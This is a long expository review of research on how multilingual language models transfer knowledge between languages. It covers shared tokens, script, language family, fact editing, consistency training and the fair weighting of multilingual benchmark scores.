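The researchers tested the two conditions separately. To change how well the language predicts the answer, they added the same new facts to the training text in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and the other made the imbalance worse. Neither version contained more facts stated in both languages, but accuracy in the other language was higher with the balanced text. This is direct evidence for shared subject matter, one of the explanations in the first section, because a model gains less from telling two languages apart if their texts mention the same places.

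To change how easy the languages are to recognise, the researchers used single characters as tokens instead of whole words. They trained one group of models on both languages in lower case, and another group with one language in capitals. The capitals work like a second script because they change the characters but not the words or patterns. Transfer was better when both languages were in lower case.

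But the capitals also removed the characters that the two languages shared. The result therefore fits the explanation about recognising languages and the idea that shared tokens help directly, by connecting the two languages, equally well. In a more specific experiment, where no single token gave the language away, the researchers added more sentence patterns, which made it harder for a model to sort the patterns into two languages. Transfer improved substantially. Training on ten times as many facts, or for ten times as long, did not help.

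Blum and colleagues use this account to explain why Greek often does badly in studies of real models although it is Indo-European. No other major language uses its alphabet, so a model can recognise Greek from a single letter. Indonesian is unrelated to English but uses the same alphabet, and it transfers better with English than other Asian languages do.

They also repeated Qi and colleagues' analysis linking vocabulary overlap to consistent answers, using Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. For pairs that included English, the average correlation was 0.69, similar to the figures for the older models. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, so overlap accounts for 18 to 72 percent of the variation. The link clearly holds in newer models too, but this part of the study is observational and has the same confounders as before.

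The invented languages have no grammar of their own and spell every answer identically, so the experiments can't show whether similar grammar would also make representations more similar. Both the representations and the accuracy changed when the researchers changed the training text, but the researchers didn't alter the representations directly.

### Carrying a grammatical rule into another language

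If similar grammar helps a model share what it learns between languages, the benefit should be clearest for a grammatical rule. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with subject-verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with *dogs*, although *donkey* is nearer. Most sentences are ambiguous evidence for this rule. "Dogs play", for example, is correct whether verbs agree with their subject or with the nearest noun.

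1. The researchers trained a small model on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in English, German, Russian or Japanese. In one version of the text, half of the data consisted of sentences that help to reveal the correct rule. In the other version, they removed all such sentences.
2. They froze the main part of the network and trained only its vocabulary on English text, again without any revealing sentences.
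3. They tested whether the model preferred the correct English verb when a noun of the other number came between it and the subject.

Any advantage for models that had seen revealing sentences in step 1 must come from the first language. The researchers also varied how many tokens the first and second languages shared. The table shows the advantage on CLAMS, a test with constructed sentences, in percentage points averaged over three training runs.

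| First language | Full overlap | 1,000 shared tokens | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The English row is the most revealing because its two languages have identical grammar, ancestry and subject matter. With no overlap, the "second language" is English with a new number for every word, yet the model carried over at most a trace of the rule. With 1,000 shared tokens, it did as well as with full overlap, although it took longer to reach that level.

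The order of the other three languages matches their relatedness to English, but there are simpler explanations. Japanese verbs don't change to agree with a singular or plural subject, so a model can learn very little about the English rule from Japanese text. Russian word order is freer than German word order, which may make the evidence less clear. German also shares more words with English than Russian or Japanese does.

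All the effects are small. Even the best models in the table chose the right verb about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On a second test, which used sentences from real texts, only the English models showed a reliable advantage, and the German estimate was slightly negative. Freezing the network also makes the task harder than ordinary training, where the weights can adapt to the new vocabulary.

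Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, changed one property of a language at a time and measured how well training on the altered version transferred to real languages. The way words combine into larger units contributed more to transfer than the order of phrases or the tendency of certain words to occur together, both of which contributed little. URIEL's distances may therefore give word order too much weight, since they count differences in it more than once.

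Training on structure without words is a poor substitute for training on English. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, trained small models on sequences of matching brackets, then adapted only their vocabulary to English children's stories. The average prediction error per token was 2.4 to 2.8, depending on the pattern of the brackets, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on English from the start. The study did not include an untrained network adapted in the same way, so it is unknown how much the bracket training helped overall.

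### Which real languages help each other

Invented languages and new token numbers give researchers control, but real languages are needed to show how large the effects are in practice. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 very small models to predict text in 252 languages. They chose a target language, added text in ten others, and calculated how much extra text in the target language would have given the same improvement. From the languages with enough text, they picked either the ten most similar to the target or the ten least similar, measuring similarity by a combination of grammar, geography and shared tokens.

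For a language with 1 million tokens of text, adding similar languages helped at best as much as 33 percent more text in that language, while adding dissimilar ones helped as much as 22 percent more. Two thirds of the benefit therefore did not depend on similarity. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages did harm, which in the largest models was equivalent to losing 63 percent of the language's own text. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to a lack of capacity, since even the largest models had only about 45 million parameters.

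Grammar seemed to matter far more than vocabulary. Similar grammar accounted for 24.2 percent of the variation in results for small languages, and adding geography and shared tokens raised this only to 26.4 percent. This need not contradict the experiments with renumbered tokens, because Chang and colleagues varied the different kinds of similarity together. Their comparison of them is therefore as correlational as the studies of finished models, and they note that similar grammar may stand in for relatedness. They also measured how well a model predicts text in a language such as Galician, which is different from whether it can use in Galician what it learned in Portuguese.

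Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used much larger models, with 2 billion parameters, to measure how much one language helps another. They trained one model on the target language alone and another on an equal mixture of the target and a source language. The score depends on how many tokens the mixed model needs to reach the same prediction error:

transfer score = (2d − b) ÷ d

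Here *d* is the number of tokens the single-language model needs, 42 billion, and *b* is the number the mixed model needs. If the mixed model needs 84 billion, half of them are in the target language, so the source language neither helped nor harmed and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. On the formula's scale, these scores mean the mixed models would need about 94 and 100 billion tokens, respectively. Both averages are negative, so a shared script usually reduced the harm rather than producing a benefit. Some closely related languages did help each other, including Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; and Indonesian and Malay. A shared language family also raised scores, though by less than a shared script,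 and Longpre and colleagues conclude that each makes its own contribution.

That conclusion needs some caution, because they directly measured only pairs among ten languages. They estimated the rest of the 1,444 scores from experiments that needed less computation, training a multilingual model further on one language and measuring the effect on the others. In tests on pairs with known scores, the estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation. Five of the ten languages (English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese) are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. If Chinese and Japanese count as having different scripts, only five of the 45 pairs share a script without sharing a family, and all five include Vietnamese. The direct evidence that separates script from family comes only from pairs that include Vietnamese, Russian or Hindi.

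Script and family don't explain every score in the matrix. Hebrew was among the five most helpful sources for 11 of 30 target languages, although it differs in script and family from nearly all the languages in the study. Urdu had clearly negative scores with every other language, which suggests that scarce or poor text can outweigh the benefit of having close relatives.

The scores also depend on direction. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A, with a correlation of −0.11. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but pairs with different scripts and families were often lopsided. The amount of training can create a similar imbalance. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that in bilingual models, the dominant language had a stronger influence on predictions in the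 other language. Symmetric measures such as RankC would not detect these imbalances.

Differences between language pairs appeared early in training and changed little afterwards, but they varied with model size. Larger models benefited a little more from helpful pairs, but the main change was that harmful pairs reduced their performance less. The advantage of a related language therefore probably shrinks as models grow.

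### Is anything left for descent?

Shared tokens are the only property that experiments with real languages have clearly shown to cause transfer. The evidence that shared subject matter also causes it comes only from invented languages. The effect of script is harder to judge because no experiment here changed a real language's script while keeping its shared tokens the same. With full overlap, the models that Kallini and colleagues trained did better in Chinese and Arabic than in Turkish and Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet. A different script is evidently no great obstacle to transfer if the texts share enough tokens, though the Turkish and Swahili collections were also smaller and were repeated more often during training.

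Descent could still have a separate effect through grammar, and two older experiments support that possibility. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) used "Fake-English", which is English with every character replaced so that it shared no tokens with any other language. Models trained on it still transferred well, and much better to Spanish than to Hindi or Russian. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) likewise found that common representations could emerge for two languages without any shared vocabulary, and that sharing weights mattered far more.

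However, the advantage of Spanish is not good evidence that shared descent improves transfer. English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian belong to four different branches of Indo-European, so descent gives little reason to expect better transfer from English to Spanish than to the other two. Spanish is closer to English in word order than Hindi is, and has fewer noun endings than Russian. The experiment counts every property except script as structure, including word frequency, so it can't show which property was responsible.

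It is also unclear why the older models did so well without shared tokens when the newer ones did not. The older ones are BERT-type models, which fill in missing tokens, while the newer ones predict the next token. BERT also learns a vector for each position in a sentence and uses the same marker for missing tokens in every language, and these shared features may connect two languages even when their vocabularies are separate. Chatbots also predict the next token, so the newer results are probably the better guide to them, though chatbots are far larger and learn from dozens of languages.

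Even the newer models show a faint sign that something besides shared tokens matters. For each pair of languages, Kallini and colleagues compared the 500 tokens with the most similar meanings to the 500 with the least similar, and measured how much closer the first group's representations were, in standard deviations. When the languages shared no tokens, the difference was 1.0 for Spanish, 0.7 for German and Swahili, 0.6 for Arabic and Turkish, and 0.5 for Chinese. Spanish and German, the two relatives of English, rank highest, but German only just does, and each pair used a different set of tokens.

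A second result from the same test supports the same conclusion. When a model shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings, it wrongly treated them as more alike than tokens with similar meanings in all four distant language pairs, but not in Spanish or German. The surrounding sentences seem to have helped the model correct the error when the languages were similar. The sentences could be similar because of common descent or because of the long contact between English and its neighbours.

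In these experiments, most of the effect of relatedness on transfer seems to depend on shared tokens, which need not come from a common ancestor. With full overlap, Spanish scored 75 percent and German 69, although German is more closely related to English. English loanwords from French and Latin often look much like their Spanish counterparts, and a model's token numbers do not record whether a word was inherited or borrowed.

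## Does a fact changed in one language change in its relatives?

Suppose researchers edit a trained model so that it says in English that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. If the model then gives the same false answer in Dutch but not in Korean, its English and Dutch answers must depend on something that its Korean answer does not. The model can't have learned the false answer from Dutch text, whereas it may have learned a true fact separately in each language.

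Researchers who change a fact in one language and check it in others can choose the fact but can't control how the languages differ. They can therefore still mistake an effect of script or training data for an effect of common ancestry.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Qi and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with a small experiment of this kind on BLOOM-3b. They used ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. ROME treats one of the network's early layers as a lookup table. When the model reads "Steve Jobs", the layer receives a list of numbers *k* and returns another list, which later layers use to predict a word such as "Apple". ROME works out a list *v* that would favour "Microsoft" instead, then adjusts the layer's weights *W* just enough to return it:

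W′ = W + a·bᵀ, with *a* and *b* chosen so that W′k = v

The researchers made six such edits, all in English, to sentences about Steve Jobs, Elon Musk, an IBM program and an Intel chip. They chose sentences that the model had completed correctly, with names made up of the same tokens in every language tested. They then compared the model's probabilities for the true and false answers:

share of the false answer = P(false) ÷ (P(true) + P(false))

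Before the edits this share was never above 0.18. After the edit to "Steve Jobs worked for", it was 0.81 in English, 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but only 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek.

These are the languages from the BLOOM example in the first section, and they let us distinguish the effect of ancestry from that of training data. The table shows the average share of the false answer over all six edits.

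| | In BLOOM's training text | Not in BLOOM's training text |
|---|---|---|
| Related to English | Spanish, 0.76 | Greek, 0.18 |
| Not related to English | Vietnamese, 0.74 | Hungarian, 0.31 |

Training data makes a difference of 0.58 among the related languages and 0.43 among the unrelated ones. Spanish and Vietnamese score almost the same despite their different ancestry, and Greek even scores lower than Hungarian. As in the earlier example, the alphabet can't explain the main gap either.

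Qi and colleagues point out that the edits spread to the two languages that already had a high RankC with English (52 and 49 percent, compared with 26 and 24 for Hungarian and Greek). They suggest that consistency predicts where new facts will spread. But BLOOM-3b can barely process Hungarian or Greek, which could explain both the low RankC and why the edits didn't spread to them. It answered 16 and 20 percent of questions correctly in those languages, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

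The shares also don't show how the probabilities themselves changed. In five of the six edits, the false answer became less likely in English. The Steve Jobs edit, for example, cut the probability of the false answer, "Microsoft", from 2.2 percent to 0.61 percent, and that of the true answer, "Apple", from 41 percent to 0.14 percent. The edits mainly made the true answer less likely, and mainly this effect spread to Spanish and Vietnamese.

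After the IBM edit, the odds of the false answer against the true one rose about 40-fold in both Spanish and Hungarian, and about 30-fold in Greek. The model still gave the true answer in Hungarian and Greek because that answer had a bigger lead before the edit. In the other five edits, though, the odds rose much more in Spanish and Vietnamese.

BLOOM processes a sentence from left to right, so the words after a name can't affect how the model represents the name. If a sentence opens with "Steve Jobs", the edit changes the representation of those words in exactly the same way whether the rest is in Spanish or Hungarian. (The match may not be exact in Greek, which often puts an article before the name.) The difference between languages must arise later, when the model processes the words for "worked for" and predicts an employer. This fits the idea that languages can share stored knowledge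 but the model needs a separate way to retrieve it in each one.

Six edits to four subjects in one small model from 2022 can't establish a rule, but they show that a fact changed in one language can carry over fully to an unrelated one.

### Putting the false fact in the prompt

A chatbot with web search may read a page in one language and answer a question in another. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the page is wrong. They put the false information in the prompt for eight models, without changing the models' weights.

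In one test, the researchers paired 100 questions with documents that contained a wrong answer, such as that the United States won the most medals at the 2018 Winter Olympics (Norway did). They machine-translated the questions and documents from English into 26 other languages and combined each question language with each document language. The score is the share of questions on which the model repeats the document's error.

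A harder test gives the model a new fact and asks about its consequences. If the prompt states that Philips developed Mac OS 8, the model should name the head of Philips when asked who runs the company that developed Mac OS 8. The table shows average scores between languages in the same group.

| Group | Training text | Repeats the error, Llama3-8B | Repeats the error, Llama3-70B | Uses the new fact, Llama3-8B | Uses the new fact, Llama3-70B |
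|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | High | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Italic (Romance) | High | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Balto-Slavic | Medium | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Indo-Iranian | Low | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Dravidian | Low | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Every score in the table is for related languages, yet false information spreads almost twice as well among the Romance languages as among the Dravidian ones, so relatedness alone can't explain the scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. The scores do rise with the amount of training data, but they also rise with how far the languages in a group share a script. The Germanic and Romance languages in the test all use Latin letters, the Slavic ones are split between Latin and Cyrillic, and Malayalam and Kannada each have their own script. A model can copy a false name unchanged from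 a Dutch document into a German answer, but it has to respell the name to carry it from Malayalam to Kannada.

Sailor-7B, which is Qwen1.5-7B with extra training on South-East Asian data, again offers some evidence for the role of data. After the extra training, the spread of errors fell from 0.34 to 0.14 among Dravidian languages and rose from 0.77 to 0.84 among Germanic ones, although the languages' scripts and family ties had not changed.

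Chinese shows that plentiful data isn't enough either. In Llama3-8B, the score was about 0.6 when both the document and the question were in Chinese, but only about 0.3 when one was in Chinese and the other in a different language. Arabic was similarly isolated. Wang and colleagues attribute this to neither language having a relative in their sample. Script is an equally good explanation, and testing an unrelated language with Latin letters, such as Vietnamese, would better separate the two.

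Larger models narrowed the gap between Germanic and Dravidian languages only when the task required some reasoning. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, the Dravidian score for using a new fact rose from 0.02 to 0.23, while the Germanic score barely changed. The scores for repeating an error barely changed in either group. A low score on the reasoning task may also reflect only missing background knowledge, such as not knowing in Kannada who runs Philips.

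These experiments measure how well a model reads and reuses a text it is given, not how it stores facts. A high score isn't necessarily good. Dutch speakers benefit more from correct German pages than Kannada speakers do from correct Malayalam ones, but they are also more exposed to errors in German pages.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Besides changing a single fact, developers can train a model to give the same answers in two languages and see which languages' answers change. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this training called direct consistency optimization (DCO). It needs translated questions with lists of possible answers, but nobody has to mark the right ones.

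DCO combines the model's own probabilities in the two languages and trains the model towards the result. For English and Swahili, the targets for each possible answer *y* are:

new English probability ∝ P_English(y) · P_Swahili(y)^β₁

new Swahili probability ∝ P_Swahili(y) · P_English(y)^β₂

The exponents β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each language influences the other, and their product is 1. When both exponents are 1, the target favors the model's answer in the language where it is more confident. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 80 percent in English but 40 percent in Swahili. The products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, so the target is 73 percent for A in both languages.

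This usually raises accuracy, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues checked this in Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU, the exam test described earlier. The entropy of its answers, a measure of uncertainty, averaged 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

When five models were trained on 12 languages at once, their average RankC rose by between 2.7 points (Qwen3-14B, which started with the highest score) and 10.6 points (Qwen2.5-14B). Accuracy also rose in all five, slightly in some and substantially in others. Training the models to prefer correct answers over wrong ones, without trying to match their answers across languages, raised RankC by 1.3 to 12.3 points, so a model can become much more consistent just by becoming more accurate.

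In September 2026, Qi, Wang and colleagues compared DCO with three other methods:

- INCLINE, the activation-adjusting method mentioned earlier, learns from translated sentences how to move other languages towards English. It leaves the weights unchanged.
- CALM asks the model the same question in many languages and trains it to prefer the majority answer.
- English alignment trains the model to prefer a translation of its own English answer.

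The table shows the range of changes, in percentage points, across three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Aya-Expanse-8B) and three tests. INCLINE works on one language at a time, paired with English, while the other methods train the models on all the languages together.

| Method | Change in RankC | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| INCLINE | −15.7 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +0.1 |
| CALM | +0.1 to +2.4 | −0.6 to +2.1 |
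| English alignment | −1.4 to +21.0 | −13.4 to +18.1 |
| DCO | +7.5 to +20.4 | +0.8 to +19.6 |

DCO was the only method that always helped. Only 39 to 60 percent of the majority answers CALM chose were correct, which hurt its results. English alignment worked well when the answers were names but badly when they were option letters. An independent comparison would be useful, because three of this comparison's five authors also helped develop DCO, and both INCLINE and CALM did worse here than in their original papers.

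### What agreement can cost

DCO can greatly reduce accuracy when a model is very weak in one of the languages. When Liu and colleagues trained English together with Yoruba, giving each language equal weight, consistency rose from 46 to 57 percent, largely because the model got worse in English. English accuracy fell by 16 points, and Yoruba accuracy also fell slightly. With Swahili, English accuracy fell by 5 points and Swahili accuracy rose by 2.

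Unequal exponents prevent most of this. In the invented example, setting β₁ to 0.1 and β₂ to 10 leaves English almost unchanged, at 79 percent for A, and moves Swahili to nearly 100 percent. In real tests with these settings, Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points, English accuracy held steady, and consistency rose by 7 points instead of 10. But any error in English now strongly shifts the Swahili answer too.

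The gains may also be narrower than they look, because much of what models learn from DCO seems to concern how to pick an answer in a given format, not what they know in each language. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 economics questions, and its consistency with English rose by about 11 points in anatomy, genetics and mathematics, but all those tests use option letters. When Qi, Wang and colleagues trained models on BMLAMA, where the answers are names, consistency on MMMLU, which uses option letters, hardly changed. It rose by 4 to 7 points after training on another test with option letters.

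There are few results for free-form answers. Liu and colleagues used a related training method on two models in English and Chinese, and measured the overlap between the questions answered correctly in each language. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the overlap rose from 84.7 to 86.9 percent, or 2.2 points. Accuracy also rose, which alone would have increased the overlap by 3.3 points if errors were independent. The expected increase also exceeded the observed one in two of the other three comparisons.

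Training for agreement could also erase differences that ought to exist. Qi, Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about everyday customs, whose correct answers depend on the country. On 100 questions with different correct answers in English and Chinese, DCO raised RankC by 4.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B but left accuracy almost unchanged in both languages. On open-ended questions, accuracy in languages other than English fell in several cases, by up to 4.3 points in Gemma3-4B.

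### Do distant languages catch up?

If the main effect of relatedness is that languages start out more consistent with each other, training for consistency might bring unrelated languages to a similar level. Liu and colleagues report that this training narrows the gap between distant families, citing gains of 13 to 15 points for pairs such as Arabic and Chinese or Korean and French. These pairs are selected examples, and the full results don't show much narrowing.

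They also trained each model separately on English and one other language. BMLAMA has eight languages related to English (French, Dutch, Spanish, Catalan, Russian, Ukrainian, Greek and Persian) and eight unrelated ones (Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese, Hungarian, Hebrew, Turkish and Arabic). MMMLU has six related and five unrelated languages in this experiment. The table shows how many points higher the average RankC with English is for related languages than for unrelated ones, before and after DCO.

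| Model | BMLAMA | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.9 → 3.5 | −1.2 → 2.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.3 → 3.9 | 3.2 → 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.8 → 4.0 | 2.8 → 2.5 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 4.4 → 6.5 | 4.0 → 3.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.1 → 4.6 | 3.6 → 3.5 |

On BMLAMA the gap grew in all five models, and on MMMLU it shrank slightly in four. Qwen2.5-14B is the exception on MMMLU, probably because it had trouble with the test format in some European languages. Its Spanish accuracy before training was 57 percent, below the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's 63 percent, and DCO raised the 14B model's accuracy to 70 percent. Overall, both groups improved by similar amounts, so unrelated languages gained a lot but didn't catch up.

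The gap was small before training, though. On BMLAMA, DCO raised consistency with English by 11 to 17 points in each group, several times the advantage that related languages had started with. Differences within the groups are also larger than the gap between them. Catalan is not one of Aya's 23 languages, and its RankC with English was 37 percent, compared with 55 percent for Vietnamese, which is one of them. DCO then added 10 points for Catalan and 15 for Vietnamese. Hungarian, which is also not one of the 23, gained only 7.

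Results for pairs without English are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on Arabic with Chinese and on Korean with French, and compared both pairs with English and Spanish.

| Pair | RankC before | RankC after |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 47% | 62% |
| Korean and French | 37% | 52% |
| Arabic and Chinese | 36% | 47% |

The Korean-French pair kept pace with the English-Spanish pair, while the Arabic-Chinese pair fell further behind. Korean isn't related to French, nor Arabic to Chinese, so language family can't explain why one of these pairs gained more than the other.

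The languages with the least data are furthest behind, and a higher consistency score may not mean much for them. In the comparison by Qi, Wang and colleagues, DCO raised Aya's RankC between English and Swahili from 46 to 57 percent, a larger gain than for Spanish. But accuracy in Swahili rose by only one point, to 33 percent, on a test where guessing would score 25 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili gained less than Spanish and fell further behind.

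### Reaching a fact through another language

A model may be able to answer a question in one language only by first translating it into another. Diskind and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with six larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. They prompted each model, always in the language of the question, to translate the question, answer it in the other language and translate the answer back. This method requires no training, though it uses more computation.

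For facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the tested languages, going through English raised accuracy by 9 points. Letting the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language raised it by 15 points. Having the model think the question over in its original language added only 6, so most of the 15-point gain came from changing language. Accuracy was 53 percent when the model chose the language, compared with 51 percent when the prompt named the language of the article.

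A detour through Japanese can help only if some facts the model learned in Japanese are harder for it to retrieve in English. The detours also helped with facts that have Wikipedia articles in all the tested languages, by 12 points when they went through English and 16 when the model chose the language. Where they helped, the model had probably seen the fact in the language of the question but couldn't retrieve it directly.

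Detours could also test directly whether relatedness matters, although Diskind and colleagues designed theirs to find the most useful language, not to compare relatives with other languages. Researchers could ask a model questions in Ukrainian, with a detour through Russian in one run and Turkish in another, using only facts that it already answers correctly in both Russian and Turkish. If the Russian detour worked better, the advantage would have to come from the step between Ukrainian and Russian, where shared words and similar grammar should make translation easier.

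## What this means for testing models fairly across languages

A model that does well in Spanish usually does about as well in Portuguese, so a test with both languages counts much the same ability twice. Many multilingual tests include several closely related languages, most of them European, and developers often publish only the average across all languages. That average depends on which languages the testers picked and how they weighted them, as well as on the model.

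### What developers report

Several of the best-known tests are translations of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in English. OpenAI's MMMLU is a professional translation into 14 languages. Global MMLU covers 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.0 percent on Global MMLU and 93.0 percent on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Google reports scores on Global PIQA, a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, according to a personal blog post, *Checking in on multilingual large language models*.

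An average of 94.0 percent over 42 languages could come from 94 percent in every language, or from 80 percent in five languages and just under 96 in the other 37. In the second case, speakers of those five languages would get about five times as many wrong answers as everyone else. Small differences between models' averages are also ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.4 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on Global MMLU, and a 17-point gain in a single language would be enough to produce that. In its February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic looked at the gap between English and several low-resource languages, which is more useful than an average to someone who speaks one of them.

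The table counts the languages in four tests by family and script. The mathematics test is by Enevoldsen and colleagues. The test of long answers is by Gupta and colleagues, and its count excludes English.

| Test | Languages | Families | Indo-European | Scripts | Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWORD (false statements) | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| MILU (Indian languages) | 11 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
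| School mathematics | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Long factual answers | 30 | 10 | 17 | 17 | 12 |

More than half of the languages in every test in the table are Indo-European, and none of the four tests includes a Niger-Congo language such as Swahili or Yoruba. SWORD can't separate the effect of family from that of script, because all its Indo-European languages use Latin letters and its other two languages don't. The mathematics test can partly separate them, because it includes Estonian, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters, as well as Russian, Ukrainian, Hindi and Marathi, which are related to English but use other scripts.

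MILU covers only two language families, but it could still be a good test of whether models agree more between related languages. Its six Indic and four Dravidian languages all have different scripts, except Hindi and Marathi, which share one, so shared scripts could explain little of the agreement. The test would require the same questions in each language.

### Three averages of the same answers

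SWORD's results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the weighting can matter. Park and colleagues gave the model false statements in which a plausible but wrong subject replaced the right one. It rejected 76 percent of them in English, 56 in German, 62 in French, 70 in Spanish, 65 in Italian, 67 in Portuguese, 29 in Korean and 30 in Japanese. These eight numbers have at least three reasonable averages:

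- If each language counts equally, the average is 57 percent.
- If each genus counts equally, it is 48 percent. Germanic and Romance both average 66 percent, and Korean and Japanese each count as a genus.
- If each family counts equally, it is 42 percent, because the six European languages together count no more than Korean.

Adding four more European languages with typical scores would raise the average over languages from 57 to 60 percent, although the model would be no better. The average over families would stay at 42 percent.

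The next table gives the same averages for three other models, along with each model's worst language. Qwen3 ran without its reasoning mode.

| Model | Over languages | Over genera | Over families | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 48% | 42% | Korean, 29% |
| Mistral Nemo | 69% | 63% | 60% | Korean, 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 74% | 75% | French, 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 85% | 84% | Japanese, 81% |

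How languages are weighted hardly matters for Gemini, which did about equally well in every language. It matters a lot for Mistral Nemo and Qwen3-14B, because Qwen's lead is 3 points when each language counts equally and about 15 when each language family does.

That lead is misleading under any weighting, because Qwen also rejected most of the true statements in Korean and Japanese. Averaging accuracy on true statements and accuracy on these false ones instead puts Mistral Nemo ahead by about 14 points, whether languages or families count equally. Testers should decide what to score before deciding how to weight it.

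### Which average is fair?

The right weights depend on what the tester wants to know. A researcher who claims that a model works well "across languages" should give families or genera equal weight, or something close to it, because related languages are not independent evidence. A public agency may care more about how many people a model serves well, and would weight languages by number of speakers. With rough worldwide counts that include second-language speakers, English gets about half the weight in SWORD, and Llama's average rises to about 69 percent. Depending on the weights, the same eight scores can give an average anywhere from 42 to 69 percent.

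A company might prefer to weight languages by how many of its own users write in each one. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it is biased against languages the model handles badly. People who get poor answers in Korean may switch to English or stop using the model, which lowers Korean's weight. Expected users would be a better basis than current ones, though harder to estimate.

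Weighting language families equally has its own problems. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, point out that Niger-Congo contains more than 1,000 languages while Basque is a family by itself. Equal weights would make Basque count as much as all of Niger-Congo. Linguists also disagree about which languages belong to some families. If they showed that Korean and Japanese share an ancestor, Llama's average over families would rise from 42 to 48 percent even though none of its answers had changed.

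A small sample makes this worse. Korean and Japanese together have two thirds of the weight in SWORD's family average, so if bad translations lowered the model's score by 9 points in Korean alone, the average would fall by 3. I would publish every language's score so that readers can apply their own weights, and report the worst group's score next to any average. Enevoldsen and colleagues also encourage reporting results for each language instead of one multilingual average.

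### How to choose the languages

Weights can't make up for languages that are missing from a test. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) surveyed language technology papers that claimed to cover typologically diverse languages and found that the median number of languages was 11. Researchers often justify such a selection by naming the families it includes. But when Ploeger and colleagues used the Grambank database to match each language with the one most similar in structure, the match came from a different family 32 percent of the time. Choosing languages from different families therefore doesn't guarantee that their grammars differ.

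Ploeger and colleagues select by structure instead:

1. They calculate the distance between every two languages from their Grambank features, using only the features recorded for both and scaling the result up to allow for the missing ones.
2. They start with the language that has the largest total distance to all the others, and add the language farthest from it.
3. They keep adding languages by one of two rules. MaxSum picks the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen. MaxMin picks the language whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away.

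Suppose the sample already contains languages A and B. Candidate C is at a distance of 9 from A and 2 from B, while candidate D is at a distance of 5 from each. MaxSum picks C because its distances add up to 11, compared with 10 for D. MaxMin picks D because its smallest distance is 5, compared with 2 for C. MaxSum therefore collects languages with extreme features, even if some of them resemble each other, while MaxMin spreads the sample more evenly.

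To see whether this affects scores, the researchers compared results for samples of 20 languages with results for much larger sets. One task was sorting Bible verses into six topics, with results for 1,506 languages. The other was translating into English from 89 languages that use Latin letters. The "usual languages" in the table are the 20 that appear most often in papers that claim to cover diverse languages.

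| Sample | Topics, XLM-RoBERTa-large | Translation, NLLB-200 (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual languages | 59.7 | 46.6 |
| Random genera | 10.3 | 33.0 |
| Random families | 8.6 | 32.7 |
| MaxSum | 5.9 | 30.1 |
| MaxMin | 13.6 | 31.5 |
| All languages | 10.1 | 32.7 |

Testing only the usual languages makes XLM-RoBERTa look fairly good at identifying topics. In most of the 1,506 languages, though, it did little or no better than guessing, which would be right about 17 percent of the time with six topics. The gap probably has more to do with training data than with language structure, because the model learned from text in about 100 languages, including most of the usual ones.

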